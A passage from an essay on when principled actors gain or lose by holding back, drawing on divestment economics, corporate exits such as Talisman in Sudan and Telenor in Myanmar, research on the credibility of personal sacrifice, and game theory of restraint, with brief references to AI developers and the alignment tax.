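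Copying also fails when a rival's method has no scrupulous equivalent. One possible handicap is the alignment tax, the extra resources needed to make an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. If all of a developer's work carried an overhead of a fifth, like that of OpenAI's new monitoring, the developer's chance of beating an otherwise equal rival would fall to 45 per cent with *m* = 1, or 37 per cent with *m* = 3. Better methods could shrink this real but limited disadvantage, but they would not help with disadvantages that come from the values themselves. Even a perfectly aligned system has fewer options if it refuses to deceive people than a system that is willing to.

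Destructive conflict is a limited exception, because it gives the less scrupulous side an advantage only if that side minds the damage less. An arms race wastes money on both sides, but equal waste leaves their relative strength unchanged, and both would gain from an agreement to stop. A rival that doesn't care about a city's inhabitants does have an advantage over a group that exists to protect the city, because only the rival can credibly threaten to destroy it.

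An actor that values only growth will not agree to a slower, less wasteful race, because it will burn resources to expand even slightly faster. People mostly discuss this case in relation to space settlement, but Christiano's 2013 essay describes a milder form on Earth, where organisations that value expansion for its own sake expand aggressively while others find it hard to expand without compromising their values. How much this matters depends on whether burning more resources speeds up expansion, and on whether a fast-growing actor can seize what others already hold. If defence takes few resources, a slower group misses out on new territory but keeps its own. Preventing actors that value only growth from arising or growing would take a degree of control that could itself turn into tyranny.

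The exception that holds up best is for sacrifices that can't be postponed. When the cause is about how a group behaves while it competes, copying its rivals means doing what it set out to prevent. A philanthropist can invest for 30 years and then give the money away, but a factory can't employ children for 30 years and make up for it afterwards. Similarly, a developer that skips safety tests to stay ahead can't undo the harm from a dangerous model by testing it after release.

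## What happens when scrupulous owners and companies sell or withdraw?

When an investor sells shares in a coal company, or a coal company sells a mine, the mine keeps running under a new owner. The replacement rate therefore starts at about one, and the sale backfires if the new owner does more harm than the old one would have. The seller also gives up its say in how the mine is run.

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the classic account of that second loss in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). He had noticed that Nigeria's state railway stayed bad even though lorries competed with it. He argued that the customers who most minded the bad service had switched to lorries, and that they would have made trouble for the managers if they had stayed. The lost revenue hardly mattered to the managers, because the government covered the railway's losses.

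Hirschman argued that when a product's quality falls, the first customers to leave may be the ones who valued quality most, since they will pay extra for something better, whereas a price rise first drives away those who barely thought the product worth buying. For example, parents who care a lot about education take their children out of a declining state school and pay for a private one, so the school loses the people most likely to push for improvements. The same can happen in an organisation that votes. If 40 of its 100 members want reform and the 15 keenest resign, reformers drop from 40 per cent of the membership to 29, and those who remain are less determined.

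Studies of customers support part of this. *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty* (Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman, 2017) found that people send US airlines more tweets when flights run late, especially where one airline operates a large share of the flights and passengers have few alternatives. *Market Structure, Quality and Consumer Behavior* (Beard, Macher and Mayo) found considerable support for Hirschman's conjecture in complaints about local telephone service. Both studies are about when people complain, so they are weaker evidence on whether an organisation gets worse after its critics leave.

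Hirschman thought that leaving was sometimes better than staying. Customers who leave can put effective pressure on a business that needs their revenue, as long as enough others stay to give it time to recover. A complaint also carries more weight when the person making it could leave. Hirschman also discussed officials in Lyndon Johnson's administration who privately opposed the Vietnam War but kept their jobs, a choice similar to one that staff at AI companies now face. Their colleagues came to expect their objections and so could discount them, while the dissenters could always tell themselves that the policy would be even worse if they left.

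### Why selling shares does so little

When a pension fund sells oil shares on the stock exchange, the oil company neither pays nor receives anything. Supporters of divestment expect an indirect effect through the cost of capital, the return that investors demand for funding a company. Heinkel, Kraus and Zechner first modeled this effect in *The Effect of Green Investment on Corporate Behavior* (2001). If green investors refuse to hold polluters' shares, the remaining investors must bear all the risk of those shares. They will do so only at a lower price, which gives them a higher expected return and makes it more expensive for polluters to raise money. In their model, a polluter will clean up if that costs less than the added expense of raising money.

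A textbook model of investors who dislike risk shows what the size of the penalty depends on. Let *f* be the fraction of investors' money that refuses dirty shares, *w* the dirty companies' share of the stock market, *σ* the volatility of their shares, *ρ* the correlation between dirty and clean shares, and *γ* investors' aversion to risk. Divestment then raises the dirty companies' cost of capital by

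*γσ*² × (1 − *ρ*²) × *w* × *f*/(1 − *f*).

The effect is so small because of the term 1 − *ρ*². Investors who buy the unwanted shares can sell clean ones that move almost the same way, so they take on little extra risk and need little extra return. Suppose *γ* is 2, *σ* is 20 per cent, *ρ* is 0.95 and *w* is a quarter. If investors with 2 per cent of all money refuse dirty shares, the dirty companies' cost of capital rises by 0.4 basis points (a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point). It rises by 20 basis points if those investors hold half of all money, and by 78 if they hold 80 per cent.

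Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, reached a similar figure for the United States, 0.44 basis points, or $44,000 a year for a company that raises a billion dollars. They put socially conscious investing at under 2 per cent of stock market wealth and the targeted companies at about a quarter of all firms, and they found a very high correlation between clean and dirty portfolios. Berk told Stanford GSB, in *Why Divestment Doesn’t Hurt “Dirty” Companies*, that even a trade group's much higher estimate of the money involved gives only 8 basis points. He and van Binsbergen also found little effect on share prices when companies enter or leave the index that the largest social index fund tracks.

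One calculation is that socially conscious investors would need more than 80 per cent of the market to make a significant difference. Heinkel and colleagues found a lower threshold, more than 20 per cent, because they asked when the first polluter would reform. Green investors held at most 10 per cent at the time.

These estimates cover large, widely traded companies. A small mining company that depends on a few banks could have much more trouble replacing a lender. A literature review cited in *Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) found little or no lasting effect on the prices of publicly traded shares, but some effect on valuations and the cost of capital for other kinds of asset.

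### What dearer capital does to a polluter

Divestment might do harm if it did raise the cost of capital. Hartzmark and Shue (2026), in *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing*, argue that expensive money makes a polluter favour projects that pay off quickly, and that the quick projects are usually the dirty ones. In their model, a project that earns *C* next year and grows at a rate *g* is worth

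*C*/(*r* − *g*),

where *r* is now the cost of capital. Suppose an old kiln earns 10 a year for ever, and a cleaner one earns 5 next year with growth of 5 per cent. At a cost of capital of 10 per cent, each is worth 100. At 12 per cent, the old kiln is worth 83 and the cleaner one 71, so the company keeps the old kiln.

Hartzmark and Shue tested this on company emissions from 2002 to 2020, measured in tonnes per million dollars of revenue. They called the dirtiest fifth of companies brown and the cleanest fifth green. The average brown company emitted 261 times as much as the average green one. They then looked at how emissions changed after financing got easier or harder for any reason, such as a good or bad year for the industry or a change in investors' appetite for dividends. When a brown company's estimated cost of capital rose by one percentage point, its emissions rose by about 6 tonnes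 per million dollars. Brown companies in financial distress emitted 40 to 75 tonnes more. Green companies, such as insurers, hardly responded because they have few emissions to cut.

The 6-tonne increase is small relative to a brown company's starting level. A green company averages about 5 tonnes per million dollars, so a brown one averages about 1,300, which makes the increase around half a per cent. If the brown company also shrank by more than about half a per cent, its total emissions would fall. Hartzmark and Shue accept that a large enough rise in the cost of capital shrinks a company's total emissions, and they don't claim that divestment is counterproductive overall. But they object that an economy still needs cement and food, which growth in insurance doesn't replace.

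Their result is also hard to combine with Berk and van Binsbergen's. If divestment raises the cost of capital by 0.44 basis points, brown companies' emissions should rise by about 0.03 tonnes per million dollars, which is negligible. Critics can object that divestment barely affects companies' finances or that it makes polluters dirtier by raising their financing costs, but at today's scale the two objections can't both be strong. Hartzmark and Shue leave open how much divestment has changed financing costs so far. They also assume that companies react to pressure from green investors as they would to any other rise in costs, although a company might instead clean up to win those investors back.

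### Keeping the shares

The argument for keeping shares is that shareholders can vote. In Broccardo and colleagues' model, a dirty company does harm *h* to society and can stop by paying a cost *δ*. Each investor gives other people's welfare some weight *λ* relative to their own. Investors hold small stakes in many companies, so cleaning up one company costs each of them almost nothing. In a binding vote, anyone with *λ* above zero therefore supports the clean-up whenever *h* is greater than *δ*, so the company makes the right choice if most investors care even slightly about others.

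Selling requires much stronger concern for others. An investor who sells bears a personal cost, and selfish investors undo part of the effect by buying more. In the model, nobody divests unless *λh* exceeds three quarters of *δ* for the most public-spirited investor. If pollution does 100 units of harm and stopping it costs 60, that investor has to value a stranger's welfare at more than 45 per cent of their own. Investors who care that much may push companies into clean-ups that cost more than they are worth, because a person's incentive to sell has no simple connection with what is good for society.

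Exit works better than voice when most shareholders are purely selfish. They will vote down every clean-up, so voice achieves nothing, while exit can still lower the share price a little. The model also depends on a binding vote on pollution, which shareholders seldom get. In the United States most shareholder proposals are only advisory, and small investors have little reason to pay to file one. Broccardo and colleagues expect green funds to file proposals to attract customers.

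Even a small shareholder may have some influence without activism. Kahn, Matsusaka and Shu (2026), in *Influence without Activism*, studied 29 American public pension funds and 5,241 industrial sites belonging to 685 listed companies, using data from 2010 to 2021. They counted a fund as green if Democrats controlled its board or its state's governorship. Green ownership of a company could change because of a state election or because a fund rebalanced after gains or losses on other assets, neither of which had much to do with that company's emissions. When green funds' stake in a company rose by one percentage point, emissions at its plants fell by about 3 per cent over the next four years. A rise in other pension funds' stakes had no such effect.

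Kahn and colleagues found that companies polluted less when green investors held more of their shares, even though shareholder proposals and votes against directors did not increase. The effect was stronger for funds that talked directly to managers. The researchers suggest that managers adjust to what their shareholders want without being forced, and conclude that companies may pollute more if green investors divest than if they keep their shares.

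That would be a backfire, but probably a modest one. Green funds owned only 0.9 per cent of the average company, so if the relationship held down to zero ownership, selling the entire stake would raise the company's emissions by just under 3 per cent. The power companies in the sample also cut emissions mainly by generating less electricity. Other power stations presumably made up some of the difference, and the study doesn't subtract the resulting emissions.

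Supporters of divestment still have a good argument where voting has no chance of succeeding. A fund with 1 per cent of a company whose other owners want more drilling gives up very little influence by selling. Divestment also suits people who want an industry to shrink rather than to make each unit of output cleaner. Many campaigners would add that their real target is the industry's political standing, which none of these models includes.

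In *Socially Responsible Divestment* (2022), Alex Edmans, Doron Levit and Jan Schneemeier argue that holding shares selectively gives companies a reason to improve, which shunning a whole industry does not. If an investor buys the cleanest cement makers and sells the others, a company that was sold can regain the investment by becoming cleaner. Few funds seem to do this. Hartzmark and Shue found that sustainable funds held too little of even the greenest companies in brown industries, relative to the companies' size, and rewarded green companies more than brown ones for the same percentage cut in emissions.

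### When the seller owns the plant

A company that owns a chemical plant can change how the plant runs, so more is at stake when the company sells. Duchin, Gao and Xu (2025), in *Sustainability or Greenwashing*, followed 888 sales of polluting industrial plants in the United States between 2000 and 2020, using the toxic releases that plants must report to the government. They compared each plant before and after its sale with plants that had not changed hands. Pollution at the sold plants did not change relative to the others, and it didn't fall at the sellers' or buyers' remaining plants.

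This result counts against seeing such sales as progress, but it also contradicts the claim that selling to a less scrupulous owner makes pollution worse. The buyers did face less pressure. Duchin and colleagues found that they were 7.9 percentage points more likely than the sellers to be privately owned and 5.1 points less likely to have a rating for environmental and social conduct. Perhaps the sellers had been no cleaner than the buyers and had only received more criticism.

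The sellers also gave up very little. Many of the buyers were existing suppliers, customers or partners, so a seller could often keep using the plant's output. Sellers' environmental ratings improved, and they became 4 to 8 percentage points less likely to face enforcement action from the Environmental Protection Agency. In *The Pollution Shell Game* (Moist, 2025), Xu calls the change "cosmetic". Selling on these terms is hardly restraint, so these sales are weak evidence of what happens when an unusually careful owner leaves.

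There is less evidence on oil and gas fields, but it is more worrying. *Transferred Emissions*, a report by Malek, Baxter and colleagues for the Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group, counted the world's oil and gas field deals from 2017 to 2021. Fields went from listed companies to private ones in 886 deals and the other way in 541. Between 2018 and 2021, more than twice as many deals moved fields away from companies with net-zero pledges as towards them. However, the report classifies companies by their pledges as of early 2022 for all five years, and a pledge is a weak sign of how a company behaves.

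The report's best-known case is in the Niger Delta. In January 2021 Shell, TotalEnergies and Eni sold their stake in an oil licence to Trans-Niger Oil and Gas, which the Environmental Defense Fund describes as a private-equity-backed operator with no climate commitments. Energy Voice reports that one of the fields, Umuechem, had no routine flaring (burning of unwanted gas) from 2013 until the sale. The Financial Express reports that flaring then quadrupled, but E&P, a trade magazine, puts the increase at over 700 per cent.

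Climate Home News (2026) commissioned a satellite analysis of another field, at Oyigbo, and found that operators burned 15 times as much gas there in 2024 as in 2020. Shell had sold that field in early 2021 for $533 million, the same sum its local unit received for the licence containing Umuechem. The two cases therefore seem to come from one sale, which makes them weaker evidence than two independent cases. Trans-Niger also planned to triple production at Umuechem, so part of the extra flaring may come from higher oil output.

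A wider comparison supports this. A London School of Economics blog post (LSE, 2023) cites figures from the Stakeholder Democracy Network, a group that works in the Delta, suggesting that Nigerian companies are responsible for 35 per cent more oil spills than international ones. But international companies chose which fields to sell, and may have sold the ones with the worst pipes and the most theft.

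There is also evidence that owners who stay can pollute less. Hans Christensen and two doctoral students at the University of Chicago used satellite data to study oil companies in North and West Africa that had signed a World Bank pledge on flaring. According to Chicago Booth, these companies cut their emissions in Africa by nearly 57 million tonnes a year in the three years after signing. The researchers had data on who owned each block of land and when, which matters because a company could otherwise appear to cut its flaring by selling the field.

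Venezuela provides some of the clearest evidence on what happens when a producer loses foreign money and skill, although it lost them through American sanctions rather than a sale. *The Environmental Costs of Sanctions* (Fioretti, FitzPatrick and Iaria, 2026) compares oil fields in six Latin American countries from 2012 to 2024. Venezuela's output fell by about two thirds, but flaring per barrel rose from 20.3 to 48.1 cubic metres, so total flaring fell by only about a fifth. Most of the increase per barrel came from running failing equipment too hard, and much of the rest from neglected maintenance. After the American government let Chevron return to its fields in November 2022, spending on upkeep there rose, and each extra 1 per cent spent per barrel was associated with about 0.5 per cent less flaring. An owner with money and expertise can make a large difference to flaring, whatever its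 motives.

### Talisman Energy in Sudan

In 1998, during Sudan's civil war, the Canadian company Talisman Energy acquired a quarter of the consortium developing the country's main oil fields. State companies from China and Malaysia held 70 per cent, and Sudan's state company held 5 per cent. Government troops and allied militias were driving people off the land around the oil fields. A Canadian government mission led by John Harker reported in early 2000 that oil was making the war worse and that military aircraft had flown from the consortium's airstrip.

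Churches and human rights groups urged investors to sell their Talisman shares, and several large pension funds did. In 2001 the US House of Representatives voted to bar companies that produced oil in Sudan from American stock exchanges, but the provision never became law. Talisman agreed in October 2002 to sell its stake to the overseas arm of ONGC, India's state oil company, and completed the sale in March 2003 for about US$760 million. Its chief executive, Jim Buckee, said that Sudan's 12 per cent share of the company's production did not justify the discount on its shares, and that shareholders were tired of having to follow events there.

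Buckee's explanation suggests that a campaign against one company can lower its share price much more than the models of broad divestment predict, although investors also had a lawsuit and the threat in Congress to worry about. The campaign changed who owned the stake, but oil production continued. ONGC faced no comparable pressure at home and soon bought into more Sudanese fields.

Whether people living near the oil fields lost anything when Talisman sold depends on what the company had been doing for them. It had signed a Canadian code of business ethics, complained to ministers about the use of the airstrip, paid for clinics and wells, and published annual reports on its conduct in Sudan. If it had stayed, it could have continued this work and given outsiders information that the state companies did not. But it owned only a quarter of the consortium, and the government probably needed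 it less once the export pipeline opened in 1999. Human Rights Watch concluded in 2003 that Talisman had been complicit in the government's abuses, but an American appeals court ruled in 2009 that the plaintiffs in the lawsuit had not shown that the company meant to assist those abuses.

Later events don't settle the question. The government and the southern rebels signed a truce in October 2002, the same month as the sale agreement, and made peace in 2005, so violence in the oil regions would probably have changed over those years whoever held Talisman's quarter stake.

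### Telenor in Myanmar

Telenor, a telephone company majority-owned by the Norwegian state, had about 18 million customers in Myanmar when the army seized power on 1 February 2021. The army ordered telephone companies to block websites and hand over customers' records. It also pressed them to switch on equipment that would let the army intercept calls and messages directly. For two weeks Telenor published the orders it received. It then announced that it could no longer do so.

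In July 2021 Telenor agreed to sell its Myanmar network for $105 million to M1 Group, a Lebanese investment company. It later explained that it would not switch on the interception equipment. Doing so would also have risked breaching European sanctions. The regime withheld its approval until M1 took on a local partner. When the sale went through in March 2022, Shwe Byain Phyu, a Myanmar conglomerate with links to the army, took a majority stake. The United States imposed sanctions on Shwe Byain Phyu in January 2024.

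The Telenor case is closer to the pattern the objection describes than anything in the American data on plants. Telenor refused to do something harmful and left, and its customers' call records passed to a company with fewer reasons to refuse. Within weeks of the announcement, more than 470 civil society groups in Myanmar complained to a Norwegian government body that Telenor was leaving irresponsibly. There is no public count of the people harmed by the change of owner.

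Telenor's customers were already unsafe before the sale. Telenor had been giving the army customers' records because it believed that refusing would endanger its employees, and in October 2025 civil society groups announced legal action against it over those records. The army had also forbidden senior managers to leave the country without permission. Staying would therefore have meant running the network under military orders, perhaps eventually with the interception equipment switched on, so comparing the new owner with Telenor as it was before the coup is misleading.

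Telenor had choices other than staying or selling to M1. It could have looked longer for another buyer, though the regime could veto any sale. Campaigners wanted it to keep customers' records out of the new owner's hands, but Telenor answered that destroying the records would break local law and expose its staff to reprisals. Shutting down the network would have cut off millions of people, many of whom relied on it to avoid the army's operator. Most of these options were better before the coup, when Telenor could still have kept fewer records and planned how to leave without handing them over.

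## Does visible sacrifice win people over or put them off?

Investors and companies that withdraw give up votes or control, but many people who make sacrifices for a cause never had either. A campaigner who stops flying gives up almost no power over airlines. Her influence depends on whether people who notice her sacrifice become more or less willing to listen to her.

In 2009, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich gave a reason to expect people to listen more to someone who makes a visible sacrifice. Anyone can say that a wild mushroom is safe, but only someone who believes it will eat one. Henrich called such acts credibility-enhancing displays. They are easy for a person who holds the belief and hard for one who doesn't, so they are better evidence of what someone thinks than words are.

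Onlookers who feel judged by someone's sacrifice may think less of that person to protect their own self-respect, and others may decide that the cause is only for zealots.

### Advocates who take their own advice

The best evidence for Henrich's prediction comes from Solarize CT, a campaign that offered group prices on home solar panels in Connecticut between 2012 and 2015. A volunteer in each town encouraged residents to sign up, and about a third of the volunteers bought panels through the campaign themselves. *Credibility-Enhancing Displays Promote the Provision of Non-Normative Public Goods* (Kraft-Todd, Bollinger and colleagues, 2018) compared the results across 58 towns with 1.4 million residents. Volunteers who had installed panels recruited 62.8 per cent more residents than those who had not.

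Volunteers who bought panels might have been keener, or their towns might have had better installers. The researchers therefore looked at the volunteers' roofs, because a shaded roof prevents installation but presumably has nothing to do with the owner's enthusiasm. The effect remained when they used only the differences in installation that came from the roofs.

Three online experiments with 1,805 people then tested why this happens. In the first, 200 people read an appeal from an organiser who either had or had not installed panels, then rated how likely they were to install their own. The average rating was 5.06 out of 7 if the organiser had panels and 3.97 if not. The difference was three quarters of a standard deviation (*d* = 0.75), which is between what psychologists usually call a medium effect (0.5) and a large one (0.8).

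In the second experiment, participants also learned what the organiser had said about solar power in private, and the effect of the organiser having panels shrank to 0.25. An organiser without panels who privately believed in them scored 4.89, while one with panels who privately doubted them scored 2.46. Participants apparently cared about the panels mainly as a clue to what the organiser believed, and dislike of hypocrites can't explain that pattern.

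Solar panels are an odd example of sacrifice, though, because with the subsidies available, most buyers started saving money after a few years. A volunteer who installed them was partly showing that they were a good buy. The third experiment used habits closer to giving something up, such as buying only second-hand goods or paying to offset the carbon from flights. An organiser's example still increased people's intentions to do the same, but the effect size was 0.33, less than half that of the first experiment.

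If the Connecticut figure held elsewhere, and recruits rose in proportion to campaigning time, an organiser who set an example could spend 39 per cent less time campaigning than one who did not and still recruit as many people. Restraint can therefore use up resources without reducing influence, provided the audience sees it and finds it convincing.

*Statements about climate researchers' carbon footprints affect their credibility* (Attari, Krantz and Weber, 2016) reports two large online surveys in which each participant read one of 18 descriptions of a researcher who advised people to fly less, save energy at home and take public transport. Participants found researchers with a large carbon footprint much less credible than those with a small one, and were less inclined to change their own energy use after reading about a large footprint. In Indiana University's *IU research shows climate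 scientists are more credible* (2016), Attari said that climate researchers, including her own team, need to make "strong efforts" to cut back. But because the study compared large footprints with small ones, it doesn't show whether a small footprint raised credibility or a large one lowered it.

### Resentment of people who give more

Psychologists call the hostile reaction do-gooder derogation, which means putting people down for acting on moral grounds. Minson and Monin (2011) studied it in *Do-Gooder Derogation* by asking meat-eaters about vegetarians. In their first study, 47 students each wrote down three words they associated with vegetarians, and 47 per cent gave at least one negative word, such as "preachy" or "self-righteous".

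The students themselves thought vegetarians slightly more moral than other people, by 0.32 points on a seven-point scale. But they expected vegetarians to put the gap at 2.89 points. The bigger the gap students expected, the more negative their words were, with a correlation of −0.52.

The second study tested cause and effect with 255 students. Half considered how vegetarians would judge their morality before rating vegetarians, and half considered it afterwards. Those who considered it beforehand gave worse ratings, but only by 0.17 points on a seven-point scale, an effect size of about 0.3. Both studies measured only attitudes, so neither shows that anyone ate more meat out of annoyance.

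The students who gave vegetarians worse ratings also defended meat-eating slightly less (4.92 against 5.15). Minson and Monin hadn't predicted this difference, which was only marginally significant. They speculate that people who have already insulted vegetarians feel less need to reject their message. If so, people can come to like advocates less and still find them just as persuasive.

Groups can also turn against their own generous members. In *The desire to expel unselfish members from the group*, Parks and Stone (2010) set out to study how people treat members who abuse a shared resource. They unexpectedly found that participants also wanted to expel members who gave a lot and took little, even though such members leave more for everyone else. Two follow-up studies repeated the result and ruled out the explanation that the generous member seemed confused or unpredictable. A fourth study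 suggested that some participants thought the member was setting an undesirable standard, while others thought the member was breaking the rules.

*Generosity Can Breed Contempt*, by Kraft, describes an experiment that measured people's actions, whereas Parks and Stone measured what people wanted to do. The 310 volunteers received points that gave them chances to win a gift card, and they gave up one of their own points to take three from the most generous member of their group. The stakes were small, and the other group members were computer simulations.

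Even a choice of words can cause some of this resentment. *Non-Speciesist Language Conveys Moral Commitments to Animals and Evokes Do-Gooder Derogation* (Leach and Dhont) reports three studies of 1,409 British adults, in which meat-eaters and vegetarians who eat eggs or dairy products were less keen to get to know a person who called an animal "someone" instead of "something". But *Moralistic stereotyping of vegans* (De Groeve, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2022) describes attitudes to vegans as ambivalent, because people may admire their commitment and still find them arrogant.

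### Not wanting to be that sort of person

People may also avoid a cause because they don't want to be associated with its supporters. *Activists have an image problem, say social psychologists* (Jarrett, 2014) summarises five 2013 studies of this by Nadia Bashir and colleagues at the University of Toronto. In one, 89 students read an article about women's rights after learning about its supposed author. Some were told that she organised rallies to press executives and politicians to resign, and others that she raised money through social events. The students who were told she organised rallies were less willing to support women's rights themselves.

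A version about an environmentalist, with 140 Americans recruited online, gave a similar result. Participants saw the more typical activist as militant and eccentric, and didn't want to be associated with him. All of these findings concern what people said they intended to do.

Moral reproach does not seem to be the cause here. According to Priceonomics, Bashir's team asked participants whether they expected the activist to think them immoral, and the answers did not account for the results. The activists in these profiles were also confrontational rather than self-denying, so the studies are better evidence about style than about sacrifice. However, Corral found in *Perceptions of environmentalists and environmental activists* that stereotypes of both groups were generally positive.

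### Both reactions in one experiment

Sparkman and Attari (2020), in *Credibility, communication, and climate change*, tested hypocrisy and do-gooder derogation together. They recruited 2,362 Americans online and analysed answers from 2,204. Each participant read about Katherine Branner, who recommended a renewable electricity plan that cost about 10 per cent more than the standard one. Branner was either a neighbour or a leading scientist giving a talk, and she described her own way of living in one of three versions.

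In the unsustainable version, Branner ate a lot of meat, had one of the least efficient homes and had not signed up for the plan. In the somewhat sustainable version, she had signed up, had cut down on meat and avoided flying when she could. In the highly sustainable version, she had also signed up, never flew, ate no meat or cheese, and had a home among the most efficient 1 per cent. Participants rated her credibility from −1 to 1 and their own interest in the plan from 1 to 5.

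| Branner's lifestyle | Credibility, scientist | Credibility, neighbour | Interest, scientist | Interest, neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsustainable | 0.18 | 0.31 | 2.57 | 2.87 |
| Somewhat sustainable | 0.56 | 0.59 | 3.08 | 3.05 |
| Highly sustainable | 0.57 | 0.56 | 2.97 | 2.95 |

The somewhat sustainable Branner was far more credible than the unsustainable one (*d* = 1.02) and drew more interest in the plan, though that effect was smaller (*d* = 0.28). The highly sustainable Branner was no more credible than the somewhat sustainable one, and interest in the plan was slightly lower, although that difference (*d* = −0.09) could easily be chance.

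Sparkman and Attari had expected people to resent a virtuous neighbour more than a virtuous scientist, since people compare themselves with their peers. Instead, interest in a made-up offer fell by about a tenth of a point in both cases. Hypocrisy mattered much more for the scientist, whose unsustainable lifestyle reduced interest by half a point, compared with less than a fifth of a point for the neighbour. Nobody in the experiment had to buy anything.

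### When one group makes another look moderate

A group that puts people off might still help its cause by making other groups look reasonable. Researchers call this a positive radical flank effect. In a negative one, the extreme group damages the reputation of the whole movement.

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested both possibilities in two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and the other about climate change. Participants read about a group whose tactics and aims were each either moderate or radical, and then about a second, moderate group whose description was the same for everyone.

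Radical tactics by one group, such as dousing meat lorries with blood, slightly increased support for a moderate group, with an effect size of about 0.14 in both the animal rights and climate experiments. In the climate experiment, people also became slightly more willing to attend the moderate group's events or sign its petitions. The group that used radical tactics lost much more support than the moderate group gained. In the animal rights experiment, it lost 0.95 points, about four times the moderate group's gain.

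Radical aims are more like sacrifice than radical tactics are, because they require people to give up more. A group that wanted to end all use of animals for food had 1.93 points less support than one that wanted better farms and less meat-eating. The radical group's presence hardly changed support for the moderate one. People who demand very large sacrifices therefore can't count on making smaller ones look attractive.

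Simpson and colleagues note that their participants read about the two groups in quick succession, which probably strengthened the contrast between them. Later experiments have been less consistent. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues studied protests over university catering in Britain (485 participants) and fracking in the United States (455). A radical flank increased support for moderates in one experiment, but in the other it only reduced support for the radicals.

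### What makes the difference

Sacrifice seems to help most when advocates make the same one they ask of others. Both of the greener Branners had signed up for the plan they recommended, and the unsustainable one had not. Also giving up cheese and flights did not help a campaign about electricity. By the same reasoning, an investor who wants to persuade others to sell coal shares probably has to sell her own, but giving up her car as well may help little.

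Advocates don't need to have always lived by their principles. Sparkman and Attari cite research in which speakers with a large carbon footprint regained their credibility after cutting it. A costly sacrifice isn't always necessary either. *Green and Generous* (2026) suggests that a look of real distress at a felled forest might convince people more than an electric car does, because distress is harder to fake. Even a large sacrifice can fail if people suspect the motive. *Under the mask*, which examines bosses who make sacrifices for their organisations, argues that the effect on employees depends on whether they think the boss is sincere.

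People are more likely to take a sacrifice as a rebuke if they have already made the opposite choice. Minson and Monin describe an earlier experiment in which participants had to pick a burglar from a line-up where the obvious culprit was the only Black man. One person refused and called the task offensive. Observers preferred him to someone who had gone along with it, but participants who had already accused the Black man disliked the person who refused. Similarly, a company that turns down a contract on principle might impress the public but annoy competitors that have signed similar contracts. Anthropic may have impressed the public in this way by refusing military terms.

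*The Green Shield* (2026) proposes that employees who speak up for the environment earn moral credit with their supervisors only if the supervisors also care about the environment. If so, sacrifice would be better at rallying people who already agree than at persuading those who don't.

Meat-eaters overestimate how harshly vegetarians judge them. In Minson and Monin's follow-up survey of 67 people, meat-eaters expected vegetarians to rate their morality at −1.14 on a scale from −3 to 3, but the vegetarians' actual rating was −0.33. Advocates might therefore reduce resentment by saying plainly how little they blame others. Sparkman and Attari suggest that advocates could also talk about how they changed, so that they seem less perfect, but the researchers did not test this.

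A moderate sacrifice may earn an advocate most of the credibility that sacrifice can bring. The highly sustainable Branner attracted 0.1 points less interest than the somewhat sustainable one, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.23 points less to 0.02 points more. The extra sacrifice is therefore unlikely to bring a large benefit, at least with this audience, and may bring a modest penalty. So an advocate who has already convinced people of her sincerity has little prospect of gaining influence by giving up more money or time.

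## When does one side's restraint lead others to hold back?

A sacrifice that impresses the public may not slow a competitor, which cares mainly about what it could gain by going ahead. Game theorists use two simple games to show how much the competitor's choice depends on that gain.

### Two games with opposite answers

In the prisoner's dilemma, two sides, A and B, each choose whether to hold back or go ahead. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

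| | B holds back | B goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A goes ahead** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both sides would rather hold back together (3 each) than go ahead together (1 each). But each side does better by going ahead whatever the other does, getting 5 instead of 3 if the other holds back and 1 instead of 0 if the other goes ahead. If A practices unilateral restraint, holding back whatever B does, B has no reason to hold back too. B goes ahead and gets 5, and A gets 0.

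The stag hunt is named after a story by the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau, in which hunters can catch a deer only if they all stay at their posts, but each is tempted to chase a passing hare. The version below has the same payoffs as the prisoner's dilemma, except that a side that goes ahead alone gets 2 instead of 5.

| | B holds back | B goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
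| **A goes ahead** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each side now does best by matching the other. If A holds back first and B can see it, B holds back too. If they choose at the same time, A has to guess what B will do. Let *p* be the chance that B holds back. A expects 3*p* from holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) from going ahead, so A should hold back only if *p* is above a half. If A's payoff from holding back alone were −2 instead of 0, *p* would have to be above three quarters. Two sides that would both prefer restraint can therefore both go ahead because each is afraid of being the only one to hold back, and a visible first move removes that fear.

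It is often hard to tell which game rivals are playing. A government that thinks its neighbour wants to conquer it will see an arms race as a prisoner's dilemma, but one that thinks its neighbour is frightened may see it as a stag hunt. Among AI developers, the game depends largely on how far ahead the winner of the race would be.

A rule that binds both sides avoids the problem. If anyone who goes ahead in the prisoner's dilemma must pay a fine of more than 2, each side does better by holding back, whatever the other does.

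### Repetition and small first steps

Rivals who meet repeatedly can reward restraint and punish its absence. Suppose A and B play the prisoner's dilemma over and over, and after each round there is a probability *q* that they play another. Each holds back until the other goes ahead, and from then on always goes ahead. A side that cheats gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, instead of 3 each time. Cheating doesn't pay if

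3 ≥ 5(1 − *q*) + *q*,

which means that *q* has to be at least a half. This is conditional restraint, which an actor keeps only if others keep it too. It works here only because each side immediately sees what the other has done. If cheating goes unnoticed for *k* rounds, the condition becomes *q*<sup>*k*</sup> ≥ ½. With a delay of 10 rounds, the chance of another round has to be at least 93 per cent.

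Retaliating forever is also risky, because a single misunderstanding ends all cooperation. A more forgiving strategy, tit for tat, holds back in the first round and then copies the other side's last move. It won two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. But if both players use it, one mistake can still set off a long series of alternating retaliations.

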